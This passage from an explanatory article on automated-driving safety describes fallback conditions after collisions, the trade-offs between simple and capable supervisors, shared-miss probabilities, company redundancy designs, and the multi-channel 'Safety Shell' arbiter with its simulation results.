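An internal safety constraint ended the dragging. The pedestrian's body resisted the car's motion, so a front wheel spun. The software detected the wheel slip, entered a degraded mode and stopped the car. Without this, Koopman notes, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet. A rule about wheel slip limited an injury that the software had not detected. Törngren and colleagues hope that internal and external constraints will cover each other's gaps in much this way.

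### Conditions for the fallback

Pulling over is often sensible, because a car stopped in a traffic lane blocks others and may be hit. Cruise had faced public criticism for cars that blocked streets, and Koopman suspects this influenced the design. He proposes that after a collision, the car should not move until the positions of all vulnerable road users are known, including anyone who might be underneath. He also recommends a brief wait for remote assistance. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over.

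Engineers could write this condition as

□ (collision → (stopped W cleared)),

where "cleared" means that a remote agent has checked that nobody is under the car or touching it. W is the "weak until" from the police-officer example, so the car stays stopped until the agent clears it to move. The rule applies to every type of collision, so the wrong classification in San Francisco would not have mattered. It still depends on the software detecting that a collision has happened, and on the agent judging the images correctly.

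Stopping can also be the wrong choice. Törngren and colleagues warn against simply stopping in a tunnel or in the left lane of a motorway, and *The Safety Shell* adds railway crossings. Each fallback therefore needs its own conditions, such as those below.

| Fallback | Conditions | Example of where it can cause harm |
|---|---|---|
| Brake hard in the lane | Enough grip and enough space behind | In the fast lane of a motorway |
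| Pull over | A free space at the roadside, and nobody under the car or against it | Just after hitting a pedestrian |
| Stay stopped | Other traffic can stop or get past | On a railway crossing |
| Hand over to a person | The person is alert and has time to respond | A second before an impact |

The supervisor has to compare risks if two fallbacks remain possible. If none is possible, it needs a last resort, such as braking in the lane to reduce impact speed. Uber's software had no such automatic response when it calculated that a collision was unavoidable.

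The supervisor has to check whether these conditions hold, so better fallbacks require better perception. A supervisor that only brakes needs only forward-facing sensors and an estimate of the grip. One that crosses a motorway lane to reach the hard shoulder also has to detect traffic approaching from behind. If the manoeuvre takes ten seconds at 25 m/s, a car travelling behind at 35 m/s will close a 100-metre gap in that time.

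### A simple supervisor or a capable one

Engineers prefer a simple supervisor because they have a better chance of verifying it. Törngren and colleagues want its algorithms to be deterministic and transparent, and its sensors to be highly reliable and separate from those of the nominal channel. They acknowledge that simpler, more cautious perception may catch some of the nominal channel's mistakes, but that its false alarms may create new hazards.

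It is hard to specify when the supervisor should brake for a pedestrian approaching the kerb. Suppose she is three metres from the car's path and walking towards it at 1.5 m/s, and the car will pass her in two seconds. A supervisor that assumes constant speeds predicts a collision and brakes, although nearly everyone in her position stops at the kerb. To avoid the false alarm, the supervisor has to predict what she will do, which probably requires a trained model like the one in the nominal channel. The supervisor would then have the same drawbacks as a second copy of that channel.

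The benefit of any supervisor depends on how well it performs in the cases that the nominal channel gets wrong:

P(both miss) = P(nominal channel misses) × P(supervisor misses | nominal channel misses).

Suppose the nominal channel misses one hazard in 10,000. A crude supervisor that independently misses one in ten reduces the combined miss rate to one in 100,000. A sophisticated supervisor might miss only one hazard in 10,000, but if a tenth of the nominal channel's misses have a cause that also makes this supervisor miss the hazard, the combined rate is again about one in 100,000. The sophisticated supervisor then adds no safety over the crude one, though it would probably raise fewer false alarms.

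Shared misses, the hazards that both the nominal channel and the supervisor fail to detect, are hard to measure. To show with 95% confidence that the supervisor shares fewer than a tenth of the nominal channel's misses, engineers would need to record 29 hazards that the nominal channel missed, and the supervisor would have to catch all of them. If the nominal channel misses one hazard in 10,000, that would take about 290,000 recorded hazards. Adding radar to cameras gives engineers a physical reason to expect fewer shared misses, but both channels can still rely on the same map or the same mistaken assumption about how pedestrians behave.

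Törngren and colleagues rely on safety practices at the design stage to prevent common-cause faults. They make neither channel responsible for detecting these faults during a drive.

### Company designs

Published company designs differ in how independent their checks are. *The Safety Shell* surveys several, including Nvidia's Safety Force Field (2019), which, like RSS, checks planned movements against safe distances. The paper classes it as a design with a single perception system, so the check can't catch objects that system misses.

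The survey also covers a design with three perception systems, based partly on a description Mobileye published in 2018. Two are safety systems that run alongside the nominal one, and all three are built differently. If a command would violate the RSS limits according to any of the three, the car performs the RSS response instead. The survey infers from Mobileye's description that the three systems share one motion planner. The car therefore has several chances to detect an obstacle but no second planner to find a way around it.

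Waymo and General Motors also claimed in early safety reports that they duplicated their critical subsystems and used different kinds of equipment, for example in independent collision-avoidance systems. Törngren and colleagues found little detail in these reports about how the cars resolve disagreements between duplicated channels. All of these accounts come from the companies themselves, date from 2019 or earlier, and don't establish what their current cars do.

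### The Safety Shell

*The Safety Shell* describes an arbiter that chooses among several driving channels, each a complete driving system with its own perception and planner. The software checks every channel's planned trajectory against every channel's picture of the surroundings, so three channels require nine comparisons.

The arbiter's safety indicator is the last safe intervention time, which is how long the car can continue on a channel's trajectory before an emergency manoeuvre would come too late. While this time is long, the arbiter lets the current channel correct itself, so brief false alarms often disappear without intervention. As the time runs down, the arbiter looks for another channel with a safe trajectory. If there is none, it starts the emergency manoeuvre when 0.4 seconds remain.

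To keep the ride comfortable, the arbiter has to switch before hard braking becomes necessary. For a stationary obstacle, the design calculates how much earlier as

τ = (1/v) × (v² / 2a − v² / 2a_L),

where v is the speed, a is the braking that the new channel should need and a_L is the hardest braking available. At 20 m/s, with a = 3.5 and a_L = 8 m/s², τ is about 1.6 seconds. The new channel then takes over 57 metres from the obstacle, whereas emergency braking could wait until 25 metres.

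In one simulated test, the preferred channel placed a pedestrian too far from the road, while the second channel located her correctly. With 1.6 seconds left to intervene safely, the arbiter kept the preferred channel because it was set to consider the second only at 1.5 seconds. A tenth of a second later, the preferred channel still had not corrected its plan, so the arbiter switched to the second channel, which continued the trip without emergency braking.

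Ten simulated tests at 8 to 25 m/s compared the Safety Shell with other designs. The table shows the results for two kinds of error. In the first, one or two perception systems miss a pedestrian or a vehicle. In the other, the second perception system reports a "ghost" pedestrian in an empty lane. A trip counts as completed if the car reaches its goal within a reasonable time.

| Design | Perception systems | Collisions, one misses the object | Collisions, two miss it | Trips completed, one misses it | Trips completed, two miss it | Trips completed, ghost pedestrian |
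|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No supervisor | 1 | 100% | – | 0% | – | – |
| Separate monitor with emergency stop | 2 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Planning only in space both systems consider free | 2 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| RSS with three perception systems | 3 | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Safety Shell, two channels | 2 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Safety Shell, three channels | 3 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

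The Safety Shell's main advantage is that the car can continue its trip. With three perception systems, the RSS design avoided as many collisions as the Safety Shell, but it stopped behind the missed pedestrian because it had no other planner to go around her. For the ghost pedestrian, the RSS design braked at 8 m/s², while the Safety Shell needed only 0.2 m/s².

The results also show that sophisticated arbitration helps little when channels fail together. The two-channel Safety Shell crashed in every run when both of its channels missed the object, as did the simpler two-channel designs. The three-channel version avoided these crashes because the researchers left the third channel unaffected. They did not test how often three real systems would miss the same pedestrian, and they know of no method for measuring how different two channels are.

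All the perception systems in the simulation were equally good apart from the injected errors, and they correctly predicted the movements of every detected object for up to three seconds. The researchers think this probably overstates how well the simple safety channels work, since their perception would normally be worse. They also set the limit for unreasonable risk to match the experimenter's judgment, so another team might have the car intervene earlier or later. They warn against generalising from ten tests to all traffic.

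The Safety Shell also lacks much of the simplicity that makes a supervisor easier to verify. A three-channel version needs three complete driving systems and an arbiter that depends on their predictions, although the third system can be limited to 50 km/h. On a crowded street, the cross-checks may find every available trajectory too risky and leave the car unable to move. The researchers suggest that a remote operator could then help decide which of the reported objects are real.
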